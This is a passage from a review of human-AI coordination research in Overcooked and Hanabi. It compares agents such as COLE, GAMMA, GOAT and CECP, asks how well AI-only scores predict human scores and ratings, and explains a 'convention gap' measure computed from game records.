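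FCP trains equally with all its frozen partners. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes COLE, an agent that trains more with the partners it coordinates with worst. The version tested with people played one in four of its training games with itself and the rest mainly with these difficult partners. Li and colleagues compared COLE with four alternatives: self-play, a population of agents that learn together, FCP, and Maximum Entropy Population (MEP), which is like FCP but also rewards the partners for behaving differently from each other.

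With AI partners, COLE did better than MEP in four of the five standard kitchens. COLE averaged 106 points to MEP's 77 in Counter Circuit, and 86 to MEP's 38 in Forced Coordination. The two were level in Asymmetric Advantages.

Then 130 students each played ten one-minute games, two in each kitchen, once with COLE and once with one of the four rivals, without knowing which was which. Overall they preferred COLE, as the AI-only scores would suggest. Contrary to those scores, however, they rated MEP well, because it moved in a predictable direction. A cook who always takes the same route is easy to plan around, even if the route is not the best one. When trained agents play each other, predictability raises the score only to the extent that the partner can use it, and an AI partner that no longer learns may keep colliding with a cook whose route a person would have learned in seconds.

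Li and colleagues recruited 148 people and dropped 18 questionnaires that were incomplete or had scores such as zero for everything. Some of the zeros may have come from people who clicked through without reading, but others may have come from people who really disliked both partners. Excluding those people would make the ratings too favorable.

### GAMMA

A later method, GAMMA, by Liang and colleagues, generates new partners instead of collecting them. It records games between existing agents (100,000 in the main setup) and trains a generative model on them. One half of the model compresses a player's game into 16 numbers that describe the player's style, and the other half turns any 16 such numbers into a working player. The method can create partners that were not among the original agents by choosing numbers between those of recorded players, and the agent being trained gets a new partner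 in each game. A variant called GAMMA-HA also uses a small set of human games and generates partners whose styles are close to the human average.

Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people online, who played one-minute games in random order with nine agents. They used Counter Circuit and a harder kitchen of their own, Multi-Strategy Counter, where the cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can spoil the pot. The nine agents came from four sources of training partners, each with and without GAMMA, plus GAMMA-HA. CoMeDi, one of the sources, builds its population out of agents that play badly with each other but well with themselves, with a safeguard against deliberate sabotage. These are the average scores with people:

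| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Same, with GAMMA | Multi-Strategy Counter | Same, with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi population | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Behaviour clone | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| MEP population and human games (GAMMA-HA) | – | 91 | – | 93 |

In AI-only tests with a human proxy, GAMMA had improved the agents from all three simulated populations. It also improved them in all six comparisons with people, though the five-point gain over MEP in Counter Circuit was not significant. The AI-only tests therefore predicted these results well, but they were less accurate for agents trained on human games. With a human proxy, GAMMA-HA barely beat the agent trained with a behaviour clone, which is unsurprising because the clone-trained agent had trained only with a partner very like the proxy. With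 people in Counter Circuit, GAMMA-HA scored 91 and the clone-trained agent scored 54.

The table also contradicts Strouse and colleagues, who found that FCP beats clone training with human partners. Here clone training scored about twice as much as FCP in one kitchen and two and a half times as much in the other. Liang and colleagues suggest that human data matter more in complex kitchens, but that can't fully explain the difference, since Counter Circuit is one of the original five kitchens. Their FCP population had 24 members (eight agents saved three times each), and a method that depends on variety may well suffer if its population is small or its agents are too similar. Whatever the cause, the agents called "FCP" evidently differ between papers.

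Liang and colleagues write that GAMMA-HA beat the most competitive earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but their own table shows smaller margins. GAMMA-HA beat the best earlier method by 20% in Counter Circuit, where that method was MEP, and by 9% in Multi-Strategy Counter, where it was clone training. The 9% margin was not significant, though GAMMA-HA still has the best average in both kitchens.

### GOAT

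GAMMA picks its generated partners at random, so much of the training goes on partners the agent can already handle. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, added a second learner, the adversary, whose job is to find the difficult ones. They call the method GOAT. The obvious goal for the adversary would be to find partners with whom the agent scores as low as possible. When they tried this, it settled on partners that stood still in a corner, from which the agent can learn little about teamwork. GOAT's adversary maximises regret instead. For a partner $p$ and the agent in training $c$,

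$$\text{Regret}(p,c)=V(p,p)-V(p,c)$$

where $V$ is the average score of the pair, as before. A partner that stands in a corner has low regret, because it does no better with a copy of itself. Regret is high only for partners that can cook well with somebody but not yet with this agent.

With an AI partner serving as a human proxy, GOAT beat four rivals (FCP, CoMeDi, MEP, and GAMMA with the MEP population) in both of the kitchens that Liang and colleagues had used. Forty people then played one round with each of these five agents and a sixth trained with a behaviour clone. In Multi-Strategy Counter, the ranking held, and GOAT scored 38% more than the previous best. In Counter Circuit, GOAT beat three of the other agents but did not differ significantly from GAMMA or MEP, even though it had clearly beaten MEP there with the AI partner.

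Chaudhary and colleagues suspect that all three agents were close to the best possible score there, so the kitchen had become too easy to reveal differences between them. That seems doubtful, because people in the earlier study scored 91 with GAMMA-HA in Counter Circuit, against 76 with MEP and 81 with GAMMA on the MEP population. If the games were about as long, at least those two agents had room to improve. The agents may instead differ mainly in situations that arise with the proxy but rarely with people. GAMMA-HA would have been the natural agent to beat, but it was not among the six tested.

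### State blocking

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, make their partners differ in another way. During training they choose a situation at random, for example a cook standing at a certain spot, and penalise the partner for coming near it. The partner must still deliver soups, so it finds another route or another way to share the work. Blocking a new situation produces a new partner without changing the kitchen. Some situations, such as picking up a plate, are necessary for every soup, so the method estimates how much each block would hurt performance and, as training goes on, chooses the most damaging ones less often. The agent itself plays without penalties, half the time with a copy of itself and half with a blocked partner.

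Kang and colleagues publish self-play scores next to cross-play scores from separate runs of the same method. Two of their kitchens show how differently the two kinds of score can rank the agents:

| Method | Counter Circuit, self-play | Counter Circuit, cross-play | Forced Coordination, self-play | Forced Coordination, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 158 | 32 | 200 | 10 |
| FCP | 103 | 107 | 128 | 140 |
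| MEP | 87 | 83 | 38 | 43 |
| GAMMA | 66 | 74 | 108 | 129 |
| State blocking | 246 | 168 | 193 | 160 |

In Forced Coordination, the plain self-play agents have the highest self-play score and the lowest cross-play score. Someone choosing by self-play score would therefore pick an agent that serves ten soups with a copy of itself but averages half a soup with a separately trained partner.

Forty participants played one-minute games without knowing which method their partner used. State blocking, which had ranked first in cross-play, also scored highest in all five kitchens with both people and human proxies. Its cooks bumped into their human partners least often per soup delivered. Scores were generally lower with people than with AI partners, which Kang and colleagues attributed to the participants' varying experience with the game.

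Cross-play looks less reliable for ranking the methods below first place. In the cross-play scores above, FCP beats MEP by 107 to 83 in Counter Circuit and by more than three to one in Forced Coordination. With the people recruited by Liang and colleagues, MEP beat FCP by 76 to 26 in Counter Circuit. Each group trained its own versions of both methods, so this is weaker evidence than a reversal within one study. But one would expect this sort of reversal, because this kind of cross-play pairs FCP agents only with other FCP agents. They have all learned from similar partners and may share habits that people lack.

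### CECP and larger teams

In all of these studies, the agents had trained in the test kitchen and only the partner was new. CECP, the agent by Zhang and colleagues described in section 2, trained with varied partners in many generated kitchens, but never in the kitchens used for the test. Most of its rivals had trained in those kitchens, yet CECP had the best average cross-play score over the five standard kitchens and also scored highest with human proxies. In another 100 unfamiliar kitchens, the rivals trained in only one kitchen failed almost completely. CECP also came first with people, as section 2 reported, so the agent that ranked first with AI partners again ranked first with human partners. In the human test, each person played one game of 200 timesteps with each agent, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit.

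Zhang and colleagues also looked for the reason, which few of the other papers do. During training, CECP has to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating what its partner will do. In Coordination Ring, the researchers found a situation where CECP holds an onion, the nearer pot contains one onion and the farther pot contains two. With a well-trained AI partner, CECP tends to use the nearer pot, apparently because it can rely on the partner to add the last onion. With a half-trained partner, it more often walks to the farther pot and completes that soup itself.

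CECP predicted its human partners' movements better than chance. The researchers could also read an estimate of the partner's skill from the agent's internal state, and this loosely matched how experienced the participants said they were. Scores tended to be higher in games where CECP predicted its partner well. Good predictions may help, but skilled people may also be both easier to predict and better at making soup.

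A team with two people poses a further problem, because the people also coordinate with each other and the agent has to fit in without disturbing them. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, tested agents on such teams in three-cook kitchens with 30 participants. In training, they reward their agents for actions that make a teammate more likely to do something useful soon. Rewarding every handover had failed, because the agents passed things back and forth without getting any closer to a soup. They report that their agent outperformed its rivals with learned AI partners, with language models given different personalities, and in the games with two people.

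### Short games, new players and home advantage

Most of these Overcooked experiments measured roughly the first minute a person spent with an agent. Games lasted about 60 seconds, or 200 timesteps in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and people usually played with each agent once per kitchen. Such short games are a fair test of zero-shot coordination, which the researchers wanted to measure, but they cannot show how a team would perform after several hours together. They also give people little time to lose trust in a partner or to change their effort as a result.

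Many of the players were also new to the game. About half of the participants in the GAMMA study called themselves Overcooked novices. Of the 130 students in the COLE study, 70 had never played it and only seven considered themselves experts. Liang and colleagues found that players' scores rose from round to round. Randomising the order of the agents stops this improvement from favouring any one of them on average. But the ranking still applies to beginners, who may need a partner that can do most of the tasks, while an expert might prefer one that passes onions across the counter at the right time.

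The choice of kitchen can affect scores as much as the choice of agent. In the GAMMA study, the CoMeDi agent scored 57 to the clone-trained agent's 54 in Counter Circuit, but 27 to its 85 in Multi-Strategy Counter. The researchers traced this to CoMeDi's training. Two cooks can permanently ruin a pot if one is making onion soup and the other tomato soup, and CoMeDi's method of building a population of training partners avoids such pairings. As a result, the partners never learned to use tomatoes, and neither did the agent. Tests in Counter Circuit, which has no tomatoes, could not have exposed this gap with either AI or human partners.

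Some of the statistics also look too good. For GOAT's lead over CoMeDi in Multi-Strategy Counter, Chaudhary and colleagues give a $p$-value of about $10^{-180}$. That is the chance of seeing so large a difference if the agents were really equally good. With 40 people playing one game per agent, a standard test could only reach such a figure if the difference were more than a thousand times its own margin of error, which is not believable for scores this noisy. The calculation probably treated many moments from the same game as if they were separate games. The lead may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the figure suggests. (The tie in Counter Circuit, oddly, becomes more believable, since even a test that exaggerates differences found none.)

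The results may also depend on who runs the test. In every Overcooked study described here from COLE onwards, the researchers' own agent came out best overall. FCP won in the paper that introduced it and has lost in each later comparison. GAMMA won in 2024 but had been beaten by 2025. Steady progress would produce this pattern, but so would test conditions that favor the researchers' own agents. Kang and colleagues, for example, ran their rivals from the original code but tuned the settings of their own method for each environment. GOAT's 38% lead came in a kitchen designed for the GAMMA study, and Yancheng Liang and Natasha Jaques co-wrote both papers and the CECP paper. Siu and colleagues tested two Hanabi agents that other people had made and found no difference between them.

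The better studies can show which of a few agents does best with the same group of newcomers in the same kitchen. There is little reason to doubt the result when the difference is large and the order of play was random, as with GAMMA and FCP. These studies provide much less evidence about whether AI-only scores are a good guide in general, because researchers rarely pay to test an agent with people unless it already does well with AI partners. Agents that do badly with AI partners and well with people would be the most informative, but they are seldom tested with people. The Intentional agent was, and it scored higher with people than with itself.

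## Whether AI-only scores predict how people rate a partner

The experiments in the last section ranked agents by points, but researchers can also ask people what they thought of each agent. In Hanabi, people's opinions have often conflicted with the AI-only scores, and sometimes with the scores the same people had just earned.

### SmartBot and Other-Play

In their 2021 comparison of SmartBot and Other-Play, Siu and colleagues also asked the 29 participants for their opinions. After a practice game, each person played three games with one agent and then three with the other, and which agent came first varied between participants. After each game, they rated their agreement with 12 statements about themselves, the agent and the team from 1 to 7. At the end, they compared the two agents directly.

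People favoured SmartBot over Other-Play on seven of eight questions, although their scores with the two agents did not differ significantly. They preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it more and felt that it understood them more. They also considered it a better and more reliable player with a better grasp of the game. They had no clear favourite on the eighth question, which was about mental workload. The researchers had expected people to like Other-Play better because it had the best cross-play score of any published agent.

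Low scores with Other-Play cannot explain why people preferred SmartBot. Three people scored 24 points in a game with Other-Play, the highest anyone reached with it. Their totals over three games with Other-Play were 57, 68 and 70 points, against 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three gave the most extreme answer available in favour of SmartBot. Across all the games, people's ratings of the team's play rose only slightly with the score (a correlation of about 0.28), and their ratings of the agent's play had no significant relation to it.

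Most of the dislike came from experienced players. Siu and colleagues split the participants into 19 experts and 10 novices by self-rated experience. Both groups rated SmartBot about the same, and novices rated the two agents similarly, but experts gave Other-Play much lower marks for teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. The researchers suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner. Conventions may also play a part, since experts who read extra meaning into a hint can misread it in more ways than novices who take it literally.

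MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, announced that all 29 participants had clearly preferred SmartBot. The published paper supports the weaker claim that the average answer favoured SmartBot on all seven questions.

### Measuring agents without people

With only two agents, nobody could tell which of their many differences people were reacting to. In 2025, Siu and colleagues therefore looked for measures that need no human players but still predict what people will think of an agent. They had a pool of about 20 agents play with one another and calculated ten measures for each. They then chose eight agents that differed widely on these measures and tested them with the 241 people described in section 1.

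Three of the eight agents follow hand-written rules: SmartBot, the weaker HolmesBot, and RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random. The other five are learned: Other-Play, Any-Play, and Off-Belief Learning at levels 1, 2 and 4. Any-Play's training resembles Fictitious Co-Play. Participants knew their two agents only as the "first bot" and "second bot".

The six answers in the teamwork rating were again on a seven-point scale. Besides teamwork, trust and predictability, they covered whether each side understood the other's intentions and whether the team would do well in future. (The paper gives the range of the sum as 0 to 35, although six answers scored from 0 to 6 can add up to 36.)

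Three of the AI-only measures are the self-play score and the two cross-play scores. Most of the others describe how an agent behaves. Action entropy measures how varied its moves are. A player in two-player Hanabi has 20 possible actions, since it can play or discard any of five cards, or name any of five colours or five ranks. If $p(x)$ is the share of turns on which the agent chooses action $x$, its action entropy is

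$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$$

An agent that always discards its first card has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 20 actions equally often has an entropy of about 3.0. Action-response entropy applies the same formula to the 400 possible pairs of a partner's action and the agent's reply.

Instantaneous coordination measures how much one player's action reveals about the other player's next action. Let $p(x,y)$ be the share of cases in which action $x$ is followed by reply $y$. Then

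$$I=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The result is 0 if replies are unrelated to the preceding action, and it rises as particular actions are more reliably followed by particular replies. Siu and colleagues expected people to like a medium value best. An agent with a very low value is ignoring its partner, while one with a very high value may be relying too much on immediate signals and too little on longer plans.

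The remaining measures count moves that look obviously bad or good. A move is dominated if another available move is better whatever the partner does. Siu and colleagues counted two kinds: discarding a card known to be playable, and playing a card known to be unplayable. They also counted how often an agent plays a card known to be playable, which they call a dominant move because it earns a point at once and no other move does better on that turn. If the agent makes $m_i$ moves of one kind in its $t_i$ turns of game $i$, the frequency over $n$ games is

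$$F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m_i}{t_i}$$

These are some of the results from the games between AI agents:

| Agent | Self-play | Between-algorithm cross-play | Action entropy | Instantaneous coordination | Discards a playable card | Plays an unplayable card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 12.5 | 2.76 | 0.16 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 14.8 | 2.82 | 0.27 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
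| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 13.5 | 2.80 | 0.33 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 16.4 | 2.74 | 0.36 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 16.1 | 2.65 | 0.44 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | 10.4 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| HolmesBot | 20.7 | 6.2 | 2.56 | 0.45 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| RandomBot | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.91 | 0.02 | 4.1% | 0.1% |

### How people rated the eight agents

People rated RandomBot lowest and gave the Off-Belief agents some of the highest ratings. These ratings rule out a general dislike of learned agents, which the 2021 result had left possible. The Off-Belief agents' high ratings also fit the theory in section 2, since a person can follow these agents without knowing a private code.

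Other-Play and Any-Play had the two highest between-algorithm cross-play scores, but people gave them low ratings and scored fewer points with them than with the Off-Belief agents. This result counts against the Any-Play developers' assumption that a higher between-algorithm score would make an agent a better partner for people. One of those developers, Ross Allen, is also an author of the 2025 paper.

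The choice of pool may partly explain why AI-only scores failed to predict the ratings. The pool contained several agents related to Other-Play, including SAD and a variant of SAD that Other-Play's makers had used for comparison. An agent can earn a high average in such a pool by playing well with the agents related to it. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that a different pool could have produced a stronger or weaker relation between scores and ratings.

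SmartBot and Other-Play received comparable teamwork ratings this time. The researchers say this agrees with their 2021 study, but in that study only the scores were comparable, and people clearly preferred SmartBot. Participants' experience with Hanabi may explain the difference. Only 93 of the 241 participants rated their familiarity with the game at 4 or more out of 7, while about two thirds of the 2021 group had rated their experience above 5. Novices in 2021 had also rated the two agents about equally.

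### Correlations with the teamwork rating

Siu and colleagues correlated each measure with the teamwork rating, once with all the agents and once without RandomBot. They fitted a straight line for every measure except instantaneous coordination, where they used a curve that peaks in the middle. Context independence, one of the measures, is high when an agent ties each action to one kind of situation.

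| Measure | With RandomBot | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| Self-play score | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Within-algorithm cross-play (learned agents only) | – | 0.234 |
| Between-algorithm cross-play | 0.370 | 0.047 (not significant) |
| Action entropy | −0.086 (not significant) | 0.301 |
| Action-response entropy | 0.466 | 0.233 |
| Instantaneous coordination (curve) | 0.517 | 0.332 |
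| Context independence | −0.028 (not significant) | −0.218 |
| Discarding a playable card | −0.447 | −0.200 |
| Playing an unplayable card | 0.332 | 0.058 (not significant) |
| Playing a playable card | 0.421 | 0.166 |

The right-hand column, which excludes RandomBot, is more useful. RandomBot scores about 1 in self-play and all the others score above 20, so a line fitted to all eight agents mostly reflects people's dislike of a partner that plays at random. A developer choosing between competent agents wants to know whether one that scores 24 in self-play will be a better partner than one that scores 21. Without RandomBot, self-play scores account for about 3% of the variation in ratings (the square of 0.168), and even the best measure accounts for only 11%.

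RandomBot also distorts some of the other figures. With it included, people seem to like agents that play unplayable cards, because RandomBot and HolmesBot tend to lose so early that they rarely hold a card known to be unplayable. When Siu and colleagues left out both, the correlation became −0.155, which is in the expected direction. However, they chose to drop HolmesBot after seeing the results, and the $p$-value of 0.003 is right at the threshold they had set to allow for testing many measures.

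### Do AI-only scores predict ratings better than human scores do?

The most surprising claim in the 2025 paper is that an agent's average score with other AI agents, which is cheaper to measure, predicts how a person will rate the agent better than its average score with people does. The correlations don't support this very well.

Self-play scores predict people's ratings of a partner better than scores with people do only if RandomBot is included (0.447 versus 0.350). When RandomBot is excluded, self-play scores are the weaker predictor (0.168 versus 0.203).

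Within-algorithm cross-play has a higher correlation with ratings (0.234) than the score with people does (0.203), but the two figures cover different sets of agents. The first covers only the five learned agents, because SmartBot and HolmesBot have no separate training runs to pair up, while the second covers seven. A fair comparison would need the correlation between human scores and ratings for the same five agents, which the paper does not give. The 241 participants gave 482 ratings, and judging by the published $p$-values, about 400 of them were for agents other than RandomBot. With that many ratings, the standard error of a correlation this size is about 0.05, which is larger than the difference of 0.03.

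The two kinds of score also differed in precision. For each AI-only score, Siu and colleagues used the agent's average over a large number of games. For the score with people, they used each person's score from their own few games with the agent, so luck with the cards made it much noisier. If luck caused half of the variation in these personal scores and had no effect on the ratings, it would have shrunk the correlation by a factor of $\sqrt{0.5}$, from about 0.29 to 0.203. Personal scores also have an advantage, because they can reflect how one person's games differed from another's with the same agent. Nobody tested the agent's average score with people, which is the score the claim is about.

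The evidence better supports the more modest finding that AI-only scores predict ratings only weakly. Participants earned a dollar for every point of their average score, so they had a good reason to value a partner who helped them score. Even so, the correlation was only 0.203 among agents that play sensibly.

### Why eight agents are too few

The experiment had many participants for its field, but how well it can test whether self-play scores predict ratings depends on the number of agents. Everyone who rated Other-Play is matched with the same self-play score of 23.9, so adding participants doesn't add scores to compare. There are only eight different self-play scores, or seven without RandomBot.

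This limits the correlations in a way that can be written down exactly. For any measure that has one value per agent,

$$r_{\text{ratings}}=r_{\text{agents}}\times\eta$$

The left side is the correlation with individual ratings, as in the table. On the right, $r_{\text{agents}}$ is the correlation between the measure and each agent's average rating, with each agent weighted by its number of ratings. $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between agents. The rest comes from people disagreeing about the same agent, which no measure of the agent can explain. So even a perfect measure's correlation with individual ratings could not exceed $\eta$.

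The curve for instantaneous coordination reached 0.332 without RandomBot, so $\eta$ must be at least that large. The correlation between self-play and the seven agents' average ratings is therefore at most $0.168/0.332\approx0.51$. With seven data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The published $p$-value for self-play is nevertheless 0.001, because the calculation treats each rating as a separate piece of evidence. That is reasonable for testing whether these seven agents would show the same pattern with a new group of people. But a developer with an eighth agent needs to know whether the pattern extends to other agents, and adding participants would not show that.

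Three of the seven agents are versions of Off-Belief Learning, so the seven are not independent cases. Those three have the highest action entropy and action-response entropy and the lowest instantaneous coordination and context independence, and they were also among the best liked. Any trait that sets them apart will therefore correlate with the ratings, whether or not people care about it. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may prefer partners with more varied moves, but the same numbers would appear if people liked hints they could take at face value and never noticed the variety. The proposed link between instantaneous coordination and the ratings is also less certain because a curve with a peak is more flexible than a line and fits a handful of points more easily.

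To separate these explanations, researchers would need many more agents, or versions of one agent that differ in a single trait. Siu and colleagues took their agents from earlier papers, so most of the measures rise and fall together. This made the results unstable when they tried to estimate the effects of all the measures at once.

### Moves that look like mistakes

The evidence about obviously bad moves is better, because some of it is about individual moves. During the games, participants could press a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". The researchers deliberately gave no examples of such moves and told participants that pressing the button would not change how the partner played.

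Of the presses that came after the agent played a card, 43% concerned a card known to be unplayable. In games between AI agents, agents made such plays on at most 1.2% of their turns, or less than 4% of their plays if about a third of turns are plays. Unless these plays are far more common in games with people, people were evidently much more likely to object to them than to other plays. Of the presses after a discard, 13% concerned a card known to be playable. That is also well above the rate at which competent agents make such discards, but RandomBot makes them on 4% of its turns and may have drawn many of the presses. Most of the presses, 57% after a play and 87% after a discard, were about something else.

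The estimate of how much these mistakes lower an agent's rating is less reliable. Siu and colleagues write that a one-percentage-point rise in discards of playable cards causes a 9-point drop in the teamwork rating, about a quarter of the scale. But the frequency of these discards ranges only from about 0% to 0.5% among the seven agents, so the estimate extrapolates to twice the observed range. When the analysis includes RandomBot, whose frequency exceeds 1%, the drop is only 2.5 points. "Causes" is also too strong a word, because the seven agents differ in many other ways.

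A player may also mistake a sound move for an error. Siu and colleagues mention move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators thought the move was an error until it turned out to be decisive. The researchers propose training cooperative agents to avoid such moves, or explaining the moves to people beforehand.

### Studies in which scores and ratings agree

In other experiments, people have given the highest ratings to the agent they scored best with. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study rated CECP, the top scorer, as more adaptable than its rivals, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played with three agents: GAMMA, GOAT and a new one called PIP. PIP averaged 476 points to GOAT's 370 and GAMMA's 356, and 48 of the 66 participants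 ranked it first. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) collected data from 119 people. The new agent scored higher than both of its rivals, but people rated it significantly higher than only one of them for fluency and trust.

These results are compatible with the ones from Hanabi. PIP beat the next agent by more than a quarter, and people are likely to notice when one partner helps them score that much more. In the 2021 Hanabi study, SmartBot and Other-Play had similar scores, so people's preference must have had another basis. The type of game probably matters too. In Overcooked, a cook who blocks the way reduces the number of soups the team delivers and also annoys the other player, whereas a hint in Hanabi can lead to a good score and still puzzle the partner.

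A good result may also make people think better of their partner. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people who won with an AI teammate rated team cohesion 2.82 on average, compared with 1.94 for those who lost or drew. The study covered only 21 games, and the winning teams may actually have worked together better.

### Rating human and AI partners on the same scale

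The ratings so far all compare one agent with another. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* adds a human partner for comparison. People use its Perceived Cooperativity Scale to rate 14 statements from 1 to 6, on topics such as whether the partner made its aims clear and was predictable.

In the Hanabi study, 94 students played two games each with another person, a rule-based agent called Piers and a learned agent called Rainbow. On average, they rated the human partner 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4. On a second scale, which measured the feeling of being a team, the difference between Piers and the human partner was not significant.

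Rainbow had learned Hanabi by playing only with Piers, and the researchers chose it because they expected such an agent to do badly with anyone else. They wanted to check that their scale could distinguish good partners from bad ones, and it could. The result therefore doesn't show how people rate learned agents in general. The researchers also told participants whether each partner had been a person or an AI after the games but before the questionnaire, so some of the human partner's lead may come from participants knowing that partner was human.

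In one part of the second scale, people judged their own contribution, and their answers hardly changed with the partner (4.5, 4.7 and 4.6 out of 6). They seem to have felt they did their share even when they thought the team was working badly. The researchers have not yet tested whether either scale is related to scores or error rates, so the study can't show whether an AI-only score would have predicted the ratings.

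### Do ratings matter when the scores are equal?

If two agents earn the same score with people, one could argue that it does not matter which one people prefer. The score is the team's goal, and an opinion formed after three games may mostly reflect unfamiliarity. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's announcement, Allen expects that people would trust the same agent more if it could explain its moves afterwards. If he is right, a low rating is weak evidence about the quality of the moves. Rewarding agents for high ratings could also backfire, because an agent can avoid moves that look odd without playing any better, and may give up some good moves.

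The counterargument is that people outside an experiment can refuse to use an agent. Allen's colleague Hosea Siu points out that the first users of such systems will often be experts, and in the 2021 study the experts were the ones who disliked Other-Play. Some participants said they had given up working with it.

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, tested whether people's opinions of an agent affect what they do. They used Coins, a mixed-motive game in which each player can gain at the other's expense by taking coins of the other's colour. In one experiment, 301 people played a round with an agent, rated how warm and competent it seemed, and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. The ratings explained about 24% of the variation in these choices, while the player's score explained 10%. People were more likely to stay with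 an agent that seemed warm, and its perceived competence made no significant difference.

In Coins, an agent that seems cold has often been taking the player's coins. That can't happen in Hanabi, so warmth may not matter as much there. But researchers could let players choose whether to stay with a partner or leave in any cooperative game, which would test whether ratings matter better than another questionnaire would. Until someone runs that test in Hanabi, the case for ignoring ratings is strongest when people can't choose their partner. When they can, equal scores in an experiment are weak evidence that two agents are equally useful, because the participants had agreed to finish their games and people outside the experiment can stop playing.

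## What game records show about human-AI and AI-AI play

A score or a rating sums up a whole game in one number. Some researchers instead check the record move by move to see which plays failed, who did which job, and whether one player used the other's help. In Hanabi, they can also calculate how risky each play was, because the rules determine exactly what a player could know.

### The convention gap

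Suppose that, going by the hints and the cards in view, a card has a 60% chance of failing if its holder plays it. If a team keeps playing such cards and almost never fails, the players must be getting information from somewhere else. Fukushima and colleagues turned this idea into a measure, the convention gap. They replay recorded games and do the following for every card that someone plays:

1. List the colours and ranks that the hints leave open for the card. Hints about other cards count too, since a card that a red hint passed over cannot be red.
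2. Count the copies of each possible card that the player cannot see on the stacks, in the discard pile or in the partner's hand.
3. Calculate the share of these copies that would not fit on a stack. This share is the literal failure probability, $\hat p$.
4. Note whether the play failed ($y=1$) or succeeded ($y=0$).

Over $N$ plays, the gap is the predicted failure rate minus the actual one:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i$$

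In the paper's example, hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. In the partner's hand and the discard pile, the player can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3. The deck has two copies of each 2, 3 and 4 and one of each 5, which leaves these:

| | Red 2 | Red 3 | Red 4 | Red 5 | Blue 2 | Blue 3 | Blue 4 | Blue 5 |
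|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Would fit | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

Three of the eight unseen copies would fit, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If a team made 100 plays with this risk and only 10 failed (an invented figure), its gap would be 52.5 percentage points. The player's other cards don't matter in this example because the player has no hints about them. When hints do constrain them, the calculation has to cover the whole hand at once. For instance, if another card must be the last unseen blue 5, this one can't be.

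Fukushima and colleagues prove that over many games the gap approaches zero under three conditions:

- The deck had a fair shuffle.
- The partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour meets this condition. A partner who prefers to point out playable cards does not.
- The player uses only what happened in the game, and not chat, facial expressions or an earlier look at the deck.

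Under these conditions, every order of the deck that fits the record is equally likely, so the calculated risk is the true risk, and no way of choosing cards can beat it. The researchers checked this with about two million simulated plays and found a gap of −0.01 points.

A gap well away from zero therefore means that at least one condition failed. If the shuffle was fair and nobody had outside information, the partner's choices must have conveyed extra information. This can happen without any agreement between the players. In simulations, a program that plays whatever card its partner points out reached a gap of 15.5 points when paired with a partner that points out playable cards.

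### Three kinds of team

Fukushima and colleagues took their human pairs from hanab.live, a website whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions. Public records like these contain many games played by bots. The researchers dropped 457 of the 1,055 completed games because a known bot had made a play in them, then removed the plays of 29 more accounts that looked automated. That left 425 games and 155 players.

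The human-AI games came from a 2017 experiment by Eger, Martens and Alfaro Cordoba, in which 228 participants played with hand-written agents. Fukushima and colleagues simulated the 4,900 games between AI pairs, using seven other hand-written agents.

| Who played the cards | Literal failure probability | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) | Plays with no literal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
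| People with human partners | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 | 42% |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 | 35% |
| AI agents with AI partners | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 | 82% |

The bottom row is not good evidence that AI players don't use conventions, because four of the seven agents played only cards with no literal risk. Such cards add nothing to the gap, however much the partner's hints convey. Most of the negative gap on the remaining plays probably comes from an agent named Flawed, which will play a card with only a one-in-four chance of fitting. It failed on 47% of its plays, compared with a literal risk of 42%.

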